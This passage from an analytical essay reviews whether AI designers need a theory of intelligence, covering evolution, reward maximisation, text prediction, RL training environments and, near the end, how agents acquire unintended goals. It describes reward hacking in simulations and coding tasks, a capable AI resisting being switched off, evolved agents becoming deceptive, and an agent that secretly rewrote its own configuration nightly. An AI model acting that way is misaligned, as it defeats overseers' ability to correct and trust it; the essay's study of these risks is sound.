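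Ngo expects that most species would not. They would get better at things that are useful where they live, but many are too solitary to gain much from communicating, and many have bodies that can't handle complex tools. Some might quickly become so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence wouldn't benefit them.

This is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment, but it is useful because it separates two explanations of why intelligence is rare among animals. If large brains are rare only because they need so many resources, designers have little to worry about, because they can buy computing power. If most ways of life don't reward general intelligence however few resources it needs, designers have to find an environment that does.

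Ngo also lists ten features of our ancestors or their surroundings that may have mattered:

- large groups
- the calories in meat, especially cooked meat
- the need to coordinate while hunting
- sexual selection, including the possibility of infidelity
- a long childhood with continuing ties to parents
- the benefits of teaching
- the benefits of noticing when others break norms
- dexterous fingers
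- the ability to make varied sounds
- sharp senses

If all ten features were necessary, suitable environments could be extremely rare. If each feature were present in one environment in five, independently of the others, only about one environment in ten million would have all ten. The real proportion could be much higher, because social animals are likely to have several of these features together, and one feature may substitute for another.

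It also helps that designers choose environments deliberately. They don't have to know which of the ten features matter, because they could include all of them. This seems to me a good but partial answer, because Ngo says that his list and our knowledge of human evolution are both incomplete. Some features are also hard to build. For example, he expects it to be very difficult to simulate a world in which agents can handle objects as flexibly as people do.

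Other features might be missing from his list because every animal shares them. For example, DNA can store only a limited amount of information, which may have prevented animals from inheriting a ready-made answer to every problem. In the earlier example of the memoriser and the learner, a small genome limits how many answers the memoriser can store. A designer training an enormous neural network could easily lose that benefit without noticing.

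However, AI systems can skip some of the obstacles our ancestors faced. Being able to speak is useful only if others can understand, and vice versa, which may be one reason language took so long to evolve. A system trained on human text doesn't have this problem. Ngo remains very uncertain which hypothesis is true, though he has said that GPT-3 made him think the environment matters less than he had thought.

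### "Reward is enough"

The DeepMind paper *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for something like the easy-paths hypothesis. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving one goal, maximising an agent's reward in its environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them.

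Their claim that the choice of reward may make little difference matters for Premise 1. They think the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust to the nature of the reward signal", because the natural world is so complex that almost any goal requires many abilities. They imagine an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a company, even though nobody would have designed the pebble score to produce general intelligence.

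The pebble example is convincing about the highest possible score, but much less so about how an agent would reach it. An agent that wanders along a beach picking up stones will earn some points, while trying to start a company will earn none for years and will nearly always fail. Unless the agent is already very capable, small improvements in its score will come from getting better at walking along beaches, which is the path problem again.

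Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that people could construct environments in which learning fails. But they conjecture that sufficiently powerful learning agents will succeed in practice. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a score that recorded only wins and losses, but they admit that such examples are far narrower than the natural world.

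The natural world also gives mixed support to Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. Bacteria have been reproducing for billions of years without becoming intelligent. Silver and colleagues could reply that a bacterium has too little capacity to learn much, and their hypothesis does concern agents that are good at maximising reward. But an agent that can get close to the maximum reward in a world as rich as ours must already be extremely capable, or have an extremely capable way of learning, so much of the difficulty moves from choosing the reward to building the agent.

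They ask which environment is needed and answer that intelligence "in some form" doesn't depend on the details. Their examples of different forms include echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. A designer who wants general intelligence would not be satisfied with echolocation, so this answer leaves the choice of environment open.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. They say the robot must learn language and social skills, for instance to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, an intelligent human would have to add constraints, and add more whenever the household changed.

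This is mainly an objection about safety, and a robot that could carry out such a plan might be very capable. But a harmless version of the objection bears directly on Premise 1. A robot that throws every dirty plate in the bin will keep the kitchen spotless without learning to talk to anybody. So a high score for cleanliness need not produce all the abilities that Silver and colleagues list. Whether it does depends on which shortcuts the designer has ruled out.

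*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to using a single number as the reward. Animals have many goals, such as food, water, social contact and avoiding pain, and a weighted sum can't represent every sensible compromise among them. Suppose one behaviour gives an animal 10 units of food and no safety, another gives 10 of safety and no food, and a third gives 4 of each. If the weights add up to one, the third always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the balanced behaviour.

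A different formula can select it, such as one that counts only the smaller of the two amounts, so this example shows a weakness of weighted sums rather than of single numbers in general. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger point about learning. An agent that has only seen one total has no information to guide it if its goal changes, whereas one that has tracked food and safety separately can adjust almost at once. Coping with new goals is a large part of general intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accepts that one number is not enough, but warns that rewards with several parts are complex to design and bring other problems.

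However, none of this is enough to defend Premise 1. Vamplew and colleagues agree that evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness and that it produced animals with many goals. If they are right, selection on a single score, which nobody designed to produce intelligence, led to minds that don't work by maximising a single score.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the older idea that any goal can be expressed as a reward, and works out the conditions under which it holds. This is a separate question from the thesis of Silver and colleagues, since a reward might express a goal perfectly and still never lead an agent to achieve it. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls their thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that they repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. This is too harsh about the general idea, which is clear enough,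 but it is fair about the evidence, since nobody has produced a general intelligence by training an agent to collect pebbles.

### Imitation and innovation

Even if evolution was reliable, designers who want to imitate it have to know what it selected for. Deutsch rejects the usual answer, that our ancestors benefited from being able to invent things. If innovation had given them their advantage, he argues, each invention would have created opportunities for more, and progress would have been rapid as soon as people could think. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any progress, so the benefits of progress can't have driven the evolution of the brain.

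He thinks selection favoured people who could faithfully copy what their elders did. This takes more intelligence than it seems to. Someone who watches another person make a fire sees him cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling. To copy this, the observer has to guess what each action is for, or he won't know which details matter. On this view, people developed the ability to create explanations so that they could keep their culture the same, and their cultures then discouraged them from using it for anything new.

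The argument from stasis may not establish its conclusion, because many useful ideas leave no trace, such as a way to track a particular animal or win an argument. People could have benefited from thinking of these throughout their lives, even if the ideas died with them and their tools never changed. Deutsch could therefore be wrong to say that innovation didn't matter, even if he is right about imitation.

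If he is right, his account supports both sides of the argument about Premise 1. It counts against the premise because the ability to innovate would have emerged from selection for something else. But it would also mean that most people have misunderstood what that selection was for, so a designer who tried to copy human evolution by rewarding inventions would be copying the wrong thing. The right environment would contain useful skills too complex to copy without understanding them, and someone has to have those skills before anyone else can imitate them.

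Deutsch considers whether people could evolve an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual environment. He objects that we don't know how to do this without creating vast suffering, or how to stop the population from settling into a static culture as our ancestors did. If that happened, an observer looking for inventions might conclude that the experiment had failed even though the agents could already think.

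### Simulations without a fitness function

Some researchers have tried to get closer to natural evolution by removing the fitness function. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, put small neural networks, called organisms, in a row of cells. At every moment, each organism has some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. Organisms that meet the conditions for death disappear. There is no reward, but organisms that live longer tend to leave more copies.

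In one experiment, each organism had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole fell too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 time steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never let the pole fall, and its descendants took over every cell.

The researchers also adapted some old video games. In Pong, an organism died if the ball got past its paddle. The population found a position where the paddle could stay still while the computer opponent returned the ball to the same spot forever. In Space Invaders, winning ended the game and therefore the organism's life, so the organisms shot every alien but one and then kept dodging it.

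These ingenious behaviours are the kind of loophole that Lehman and colleagues collected from experiments with ordinary fitness functions. They arose because Schmidgall and Hays still decided what counted as death, which made length of life function much like a score. When they let a robot arm gain energy by touching targets, it spun so fast that it hit everything within reach. They got the careful movements they had expected only after they made movement use energy.

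The same holds for Avida, an earlier simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed. Its organisms evolved to solve logic puzzles, but the researchers had chosen the puzzles and rewarded solutions with extra computing time. Removing the fitness function only moves the designer's choices into the rules about what keeps an organism alive.

A more radical proposal, which Hannun (2021) calls *emergent evolution* in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, leaves out even the rules for reproduction. The designer specifies only something like a simple physics, with a set of possible states and rules for how one leads to the next, and waits for things that copy themselves to appear. This requires fewer assumptions about intelligence than any other method here, so fewer of them can be wrong. But it would probably take far more computation, because most of what happened would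 be of no interest.

Success would also be harder to recognise. Hannun warns that in a huge simulation with no familiar creatures, it could be difficult to tell even whether evolution had begun, and any intelligence might be unlike anything we have seen in animals. The designer would need a program to search for interesting behaviour, and would first have to define "interesting".

Hannun suggests a compromise of starting with a digital version of simple multicellular life. Biologists understand many of the processes in these organisms, and evolution on Earth took billions of years to reach them but then went comparatively quickly. His preferred method would supply working rules for reproduction and development at the start and let them evolve too. He chose the starting point by weighing the organisms' complexity at each stage against the time remaining until humans appeared. The complexity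 figures are his own judgement, and the timeline comes from the one planet where we know evolution succeeded.

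## Taking the target from human text and human judgement

Hannun would start from simple organisms, but a designer can also start from people, who already have general intelligence and have left an enormous written record of using it. Someone who knows no Latin can still mark a Latin test by comparing the answers with those of a person who does. In the same way, a designer can score a program on how closely its writing matches what people would write, or on how much people prefer its output. The people who supply the text and preferences have general intelligence, and nobody involved needs a theory of it. If this works, Premise 2 is false.

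### What next-word prediction rewards

A text might read, "Anna left twelve biscuits in the tin, and Ben secretly ate five while she was out, so when she came home she expected to find ..." The next word is "twelve", because Anna doesn't know Ben ate any. If the sentence instead ends "so when she came home the tin held only ...", the next word is "seven". A model needs to track Anna's beliefs to predict the first word and to subtract to predict the second.

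| Model | Probability of "twelve" (first ending) | Probability of "seven" (second ending) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that a number comes next | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Can also subtract | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| Can also keep track of beliefs | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Each new ability lowers the loss, although nobody set out to test arithmetic or knowledge of other minds. A model can lower the same loss by following a recipe, a legal argument or a proof, because people have written all of these down.

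Text prediction also largely avoids the path problem because it rewards small improvements from the start, unlike the breeder's IQ tests for bacteria. A network that gives equal probability to 50,000 possible words has a loss of 10.8 per word. It can lower this loss first by learning that "the" is common, then by learning which words tend to follow which, and eventually by learning to handle cases like Anna's biscuits.

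However, how much each ability counts depends on the text. If only one word in 10,000 depends on what somebody believes, then raising the probability of those words from 0.05 to 0.90 lowers the average loss by only about 0.0003. The score also rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes. If a careless writer adds up a bill wrongly, a model that predicts the correct total gets a higher loss than one that predicts the error. Text prediction is therefore a proxy for intelligence, though an unusually broad one.

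### The 2020 exchange about GPT-3

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on Ngo's post about easy and hard paths. He wrote that the hard-paths hypothesis was one of his main reasons for expecting AGI later than many of his colleagues did. But GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, had shown a good deal of generality, so he now gave more weight to the possibility that a suitable environment wouldn't be very hard to design. Ngo said that GPT-3 had moved him in the same direction.

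Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thought human text was already enough to teach a program many humanlike concepts. He thought the problem with GPT-3 was its architecture rather than its environment. He deliberately exaggerated this view by saying that transformers (the type of network GPT-3 uses) can't reason, and that some future architecture will become an AGI when trained on the same text.

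Ngo saw it differently. GPT-3 did well at language while arguably being unable to reason, which suggested to him that predicting text might not require reasoning, so a new architecture trained on the same task might not learn to reason either. He considered GPT-3's success the same kind of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, though much weaker. Shah broadly agreed, but would not rule out that larger models of the same kind would learn to reason.

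Another participant objected that environments weren't holding the field back, since nobody had failed at Go for lack of a Go simulator. Ngo replied that environments would become the bottleneck if researchers suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their time, but still didn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI.

Byrnes's view about architecture has fared worst so far. Language models have since proved open conjectures and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Companies don't publish the designs of their best models, but *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, that still uses attention, the central mechanism of a transformer. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo had already told the podcast host Filan that explicit reasoning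 might not need a new architecture, because it may be a special kind of pattern-matching.

Ngo's suspicion that text prediction alone would stop short of reasoning is harder to judge, because companies didn't wait to find out before adding training that rewards good answers. In 2020, Ngo had wondered whether people could get closer to AGI in a similar way, by marking good and bad reasoning in GPT-3's training text.

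### Turning comparisons into a score

One kind of further training uses human judgement directly. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a number r. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A gets 3 and B gets 1, the reward model predicts that 88% of people will prefer A. Reinforcement learning then uses r as the reward to adjust the language model to produce answers that people prefer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

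This turns recognition into a measure, the step that seemed to be missing from the argument for Premise 2. A judge can usually say which of two poor summaries is less bad, but comparison only works once the candidates differ in ways that people notice. A judge would have no basis for choosing between two pages of random letters, so the method depends on text prediction for a reasonable starting point.

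The judges' limits also carry over to the score. If they can't follow a long proof, the reward model learns which proofs look convincing. Because the score is a proxy, training hard against it can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

Even so, such scores can improve skills that have right answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effect of the prompts a model trains on from the effect of the kind of reward it gets. For several small models, training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. This is encouraging about human judgement as a score, but also a little suspicious, because it probably means the models had already learned much of the mathematics.

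### Tasks that a computer can mark

In the other kind of further training, a program judges each answer instead of a person. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the tests for a piece of software. Companies relied heavily on this method for the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1.

In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that group. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail in 66% of cases, so the model learns least from the hardest problems.

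Mehta and colleagues reduce this problem with partial credit. Their training tasks ask for changes to existing software, and the reward is the share of requested features that work, so a solution with 3 of 12 working gets 0.25. But the reward drops to zero if the change breaks anything that worked before, even if all 12 requested features work. They needed to understand software to write this score, but they didn't need a theory of intelligence.

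Designers can also set the difficulty without such a theory, by running the model and counting its successes. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report that several wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Like POET's thresholds, these limits exclude tasks that are too hard or too easy, but leave somebody to decide which tasks are worth learning.

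### The trade in training environments

By 2025 making these tasks had become a business. Sellers include new companies that specialise in environments and older ones, such as Mercor and Surge AI, that used to sell mainly human-labelled data. AI companies also build environments themselves. Barber and Denain give these examples:

| Environment | Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a software project | Fix a bug | Whether the tests pass |
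| A copy of Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates | The final answer |
| A copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal | Find five-year growth rates for a list of companies | Whether the figures are correct |
| A copy of Excel | Make a table of revenue by region | Whether it matches a reference solution |

Their interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is still far less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

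Investors and buyers have kept the trade growing. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments, from backers including people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). American companies also sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data, some of it as environments, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

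The buyers' standard of usefulness is mostly commercial. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for what is "valuable" and "quantifiable", and so expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A task can meet both conditions without having much to do with general intelligence. The standard resembles Jiang and colleagues' proposal to use the tasks that people do or would benefit from, but it excludes tasks that are hard to grade.

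Sellers can loosen that condition by using human judgement again. ChinaTalk describes a vendor that builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write down what makes a good set of slides. A grader can then apply their list to thousands of attempts. The quality of the grading depends on how much of their judgement the experts can write down.

Much of the work goes into preventing shortcuts. A model asked to fix a bug might look through the project's later history and copy a programmer's fix. Interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important measure of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. One researcher complained about the many hastily made, buggy website copies on sale.

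Some public claims about this market come from companies that sell environments. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He also said that skills carry over to new situations to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations". He may be right, but Scale AI has an interest in customers believing they need more environments.

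### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If the model could already do what this training rewards, the training has only made an ability learned from human text more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Two invented problems show why the number of attempts matters.

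| Model | Chance of solving problem A per attempt | Chance of solving problem B per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model beat the trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. They also checked for lucky guesses, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that an original model solved. The exception was *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. Distillation did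 increase the range of problems a model could solve.

Later experiments partly support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

But "could already do it" is generous. A person who gets a sum right once in 64 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, wouldn't normally claim they can do it. Making a rare success reliable is a large gain for anyone who can't check the answers.

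Yue and colleagues' conclusion also has clear exceptions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a family of artificial puzzles that require unfamiliar strategies. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of them in 128 attempts, but reached 100% after reinforcement learning in stages. However, *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests a wider set of problems that the original models couldn't solve, and reports only modest gains from reinforcement learning.

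Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains by adding a teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then ran three rounds in which a teacher wrote solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability before reinforcement learning continued, and pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the original models. A small amount of teaching can therefore make hard problems useful for training, but it has to come from a person or system that can solve them.

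In the most recent comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models make up to 1,024 attempts. Like Yue and colleagues, they most often found that training improved single attempts but reduced the number of problems solved overall. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024.

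Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by strategy. After training, 12.7% of a model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 72% of cases. Cheng and colleagues explain their results without assuming new strategies. They say that training changes how often the model picks each existing strategy, which helps on problems where the favoured strategies work and hurts where they don't.

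The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sensibly concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, but may produce something new at the edge of its ability.

### How far training carries over

Results on the coverage problem depend a great deal on how far the new tasks are from the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks, all of which improved. Its success rate on original features for existing software rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On building complete systems, which can take a model hours and had no counterpart in training, it rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20.

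Mehta and colleagues compared the model's attempts before and after training, and concluded that it had learned to finish work by implementing the whole request, testing its work against the request and keeping track of what had to keep working. Those habits could help well beyond programming, but all six benchmarks involve work at a computer terminal or on code, and each result comes from a single run. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They cite earlier work by the same group in which training on office tasks alone raised a programming score from 20.5% to 26.3%. That evidence would be stronger if an independent group repeated the result.

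Other experiments found narrow gains. In *Parallel-SFT* (2026), reinforcement learning in one programming language did little to improve a small model's performance in others, though a human programmer would expect to carry over much more. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. So a designer can't tell from the training tasks alone what else a model will learn, and has to test each model.

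The variety of environments seems to matter more than the number of tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compares 25,000 real programming problems with 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of exercise. Training on the artificial set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set contained. Absolute Zero also improved at mathematics after training on code.

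*Agent-World* (2026) reports that training a model in 1,978 environments where it uses software tools raised its average score on four outside tests from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains shrank after the first 500. This might mean that 500 environments cover most of what matters, or that the later environments resembled the earlier ones.

Transfer can also be narrower than it looks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes models that learned to search for facts about one fictional world and did equally well in worlds they had never seen. They had clearly learned to search instead of memorising the facts, but the unseen worlds required the same kind of searching. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks inside one environment doesn't generally prepare an agent for environments with different rules. The agents that ran to the corner of every maze were likewise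 unprepared for environments that differed from those they trained in.

### Whether borrowing breaks the circle

One argument that the circularity was never a real obstacle is that broad ability appeared without an agreed definition of intelligence. Ngo made a similar comparison in his interview with Filan, saying that people harnessed energy on a vast scale during the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it. A long but finite list of tasks might be enough because, as Vastola suggests, many tasks share requirements such as memory and flexible attention, so competence at the listed ones may carry over to others.

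On this view, the trade in training environments is weak evidence that models lack general intelligence. A new accountant also needs practice with a firm's software, and nobody concludes that accountants lack it. Companies would pay for practice that made a model faster and more dependable even if the model could do the work without it.

The opposite view is that designers copied general intelligence and never learned how to select for it from scratch. The text was a product of human thought, and people wrote the comparisons, the rubrics and most of the tasks. The experiments on reinforcement learning fit this view, because much of what it rewards was already present in the original model. If general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks, a model that has to train in a simulated office before it can do office work reliably still lacks part of it. Each new environment then fills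 one gap that a person has noticed, and nobody knows how many gaps remain.

The point about copying is true, but it doesn't support Premise 2. That premise is about what designers must understand, and they are free to copy. The point does limit what the success of language models can prove, because a designer with no human text would learn little from that success about where to begin.

The point about coverage is stronger. The accountant comparison works only if a model needs roughly as much practice as an accountant does. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people in this way on small games, by counting actions. For office work, the closest figure in Barber and Denain's interviews is that laboratories want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they use a task for training. A new employee who needed that many attempts to file a first expense report would soon be dismissed, although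 repeated attempts are much less of a problem for a model than for a person.

### The limits of human data

A score based on people may also stop being useful once a program nears human ability. Ngo worried in 2020 that a program might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn scientific reasoning in a general way, which is more than science has produced.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both worked on "Reward is enough", develop a broader version of this worry in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI companies have used up most of the best human data or soon will, and that this data by definition doesn't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries. A program that had learned to reason only by imitating people of a thousand years ago would have inherited their mistakes about physics, and Silver and Sutton see no reason to think today's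 text is free of mistakes.

Silver and Sutton make a similar objection to human judgement. If an expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the program can't get credit for an idea that the expert fails to appreciate. A cook might mark down an odd recipe that would have made an excellent cake. They would rather base the reward on what happens when the plan is tried, such as whether people enjoy the cake.

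They propose that agents instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. In mathematics, they cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues also suspect that the narrow gains they measured may come partly from a lack of extended interaction with an environment, so those results don't count against this proposal.

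Most real-world tasks have no checker as reliable as AlphaProof's. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a goal such as getting fitter, and a learned function would turn it into a reward based on measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would correct the function when the results were disappointing. The user would only need to recognise a good result, which is probably enough for fitness. For general intelligence, somebody would still have to decide which goals to give the agent and notice which kinds of goal were missing.

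## Goals acquired when only ability is selected for

If general intelligence arises as a by-product of selection for something else, the agent also acquires goals that its designer did not choose. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they came to want food and sex. A *goal* here is whatever an agent's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, whether or not the agent is aware of it.

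### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what a designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue.

| | Training an image classifier | A search that imitates evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective (what the designer hopes for) | Correct labels | Beneficial general intelligence |
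| Explicit incentives (what the search rewards) | Accuracy on labelled images | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives (what the agents pursue) | Generally none | Hunger, sexual desire and so on |

A classifier's score measures almost exactly what its designer wants. In an open-ended search, the designer can only guess which reward will drive invention, and rewarding agents for surviving and reproducing doesn't directly specify intelligence or kindness. The agents' own incentives can also drift away from the reward. For example, hunger once helped people survive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

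Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in this drift. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love and justice, exists because people stopped living only to reproduce. A designer might therefore want agents to develop goals beyond their score, whereas most safety research tries to keep an agent's goals close to the designer's. However, people who say that humanity's drift turned out well are judging it by the values it produced. A designer who had wanted as many descendants as possible would consider the experiment a failure because people use birth control.

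Tighter control could prevent some of this drift, but it would probably also reduce invention. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society where scientists study whatever interests them and share everything with one where a central agency decides what they work on. The open society will probably invent more, including weapons it would have been better off without. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations about how much control to impose.

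The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what evolution has made. But people who released cane toads in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc without affecting the pest. The fox breeders could also see which foxes were tame, which made their job easier.

In 2019 Clune worried that the settings most likely to produce general intelligence might also produce the worst values. Agents that evolve in a violently competitive world may become deceptive, jealous or cruel because those traits help them win. Ngo's list of features that may have made our ancestors intelligent includes infidelity and the need to notice when others break norms. A designer who includes every feature on that list, to avoid missing one that matters, also gives agents reasons to deceive each other. Clune published his proposal anyway,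 partly because he found it hard to imagine that society would leave the fastest path to AI unexplored.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, try to define loss of control precisely. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which some later products are always harder to predict. A safety check fails over time if the harm an observer expects from one product is no more than the observer will accept, but the harm expected from a later product is. Passing the check today therefore doesn't guarantee that later products will be safe.

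This is a fair warning about one-off tests, but unpredictability alone doesn't make a system dangerous. An endless series of surprising songs, for example, would harm nobody. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a drift away from human values, but they give an example of drift in a system that is only partly open-ended. An agent built with the OpenClaw software reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

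### Why the world corrects beliefs but not goals

Some safety researchers think goals are harder to get right than abilities under any kind of selection. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplies the usual terms. The training process is the *base optimizer*. If it produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*. For example, evolution is a base optimizer, and a person planning how to get rich is a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer may have a different objective from the base optimizer, even if the base optimizer's objective is harmless.

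The clearest statement of why the two might differ is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at goals that merely fit the training cases. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

- An agent with false beliefs or poor plans scores worse in almost any environment, so selection keeps correcting them.
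- The corrections all push in much the same direction, because there is one world to be right about.
- Agents with different goals can earn the same score if their goals call for the same actions during training.
- Many goals fit the training cases in this way, and most of them are unwanted.
- So an agent that goes on to face very different situations will probably keep its abilities but pursue an unwanted goal.

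The maze with the cheese in the corner can illustrate this, using invented scores.

| Agent | Score in training | Score when the cheese is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks cheese, accurate map | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seeks corner, accurate map | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Seeks cheese, faulty map | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Seeks corner, faulty map | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Selection removes both agents with faulty maps and can't choose between the other two.

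Soares makes a similar claim in *A central AI alignment problem*. He says that training in many different settings teaches the same lessons about how to think accurately, but that the goals an agent uses those lessons to pursue are a "free parameter". He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI becomes capable in fields far from its training but its good behaviour doesn't carry over. A capable agent would also have a reason to resist constraints, since it couldn't achieve most goals if someone switched it off. Soares says he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it. The fact that many goals fit the training isn't enough to show that the agent will have an unwanted one, because some may be much easier to learn than others.

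Small experiments show that the problem is real, at least in games. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes one in which agents trained in a world with twice as many chests as keys, where keys opened chests. When researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, although half of them were now useless. They had learned to value keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests, much as people enjoy sugar even when they don't need the energy.

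According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent can learn unintended goals even if the designer specified the task correctly. So a designer who solved the circularity problem by finding a perfect measure of general intelligence would still not have chosen the resulting agent's goals.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) urges some caution about these cases, because nobody can yet show conclusively that an agent has learned the wrong goal, and in practice a wrong goal may often look like incompetence. The difference matters because a better understanding of the world usually cures incompetence. But as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, the same improvement can make an agent with a biased goal pursue that goal more effectively.

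### Designers can hit back too

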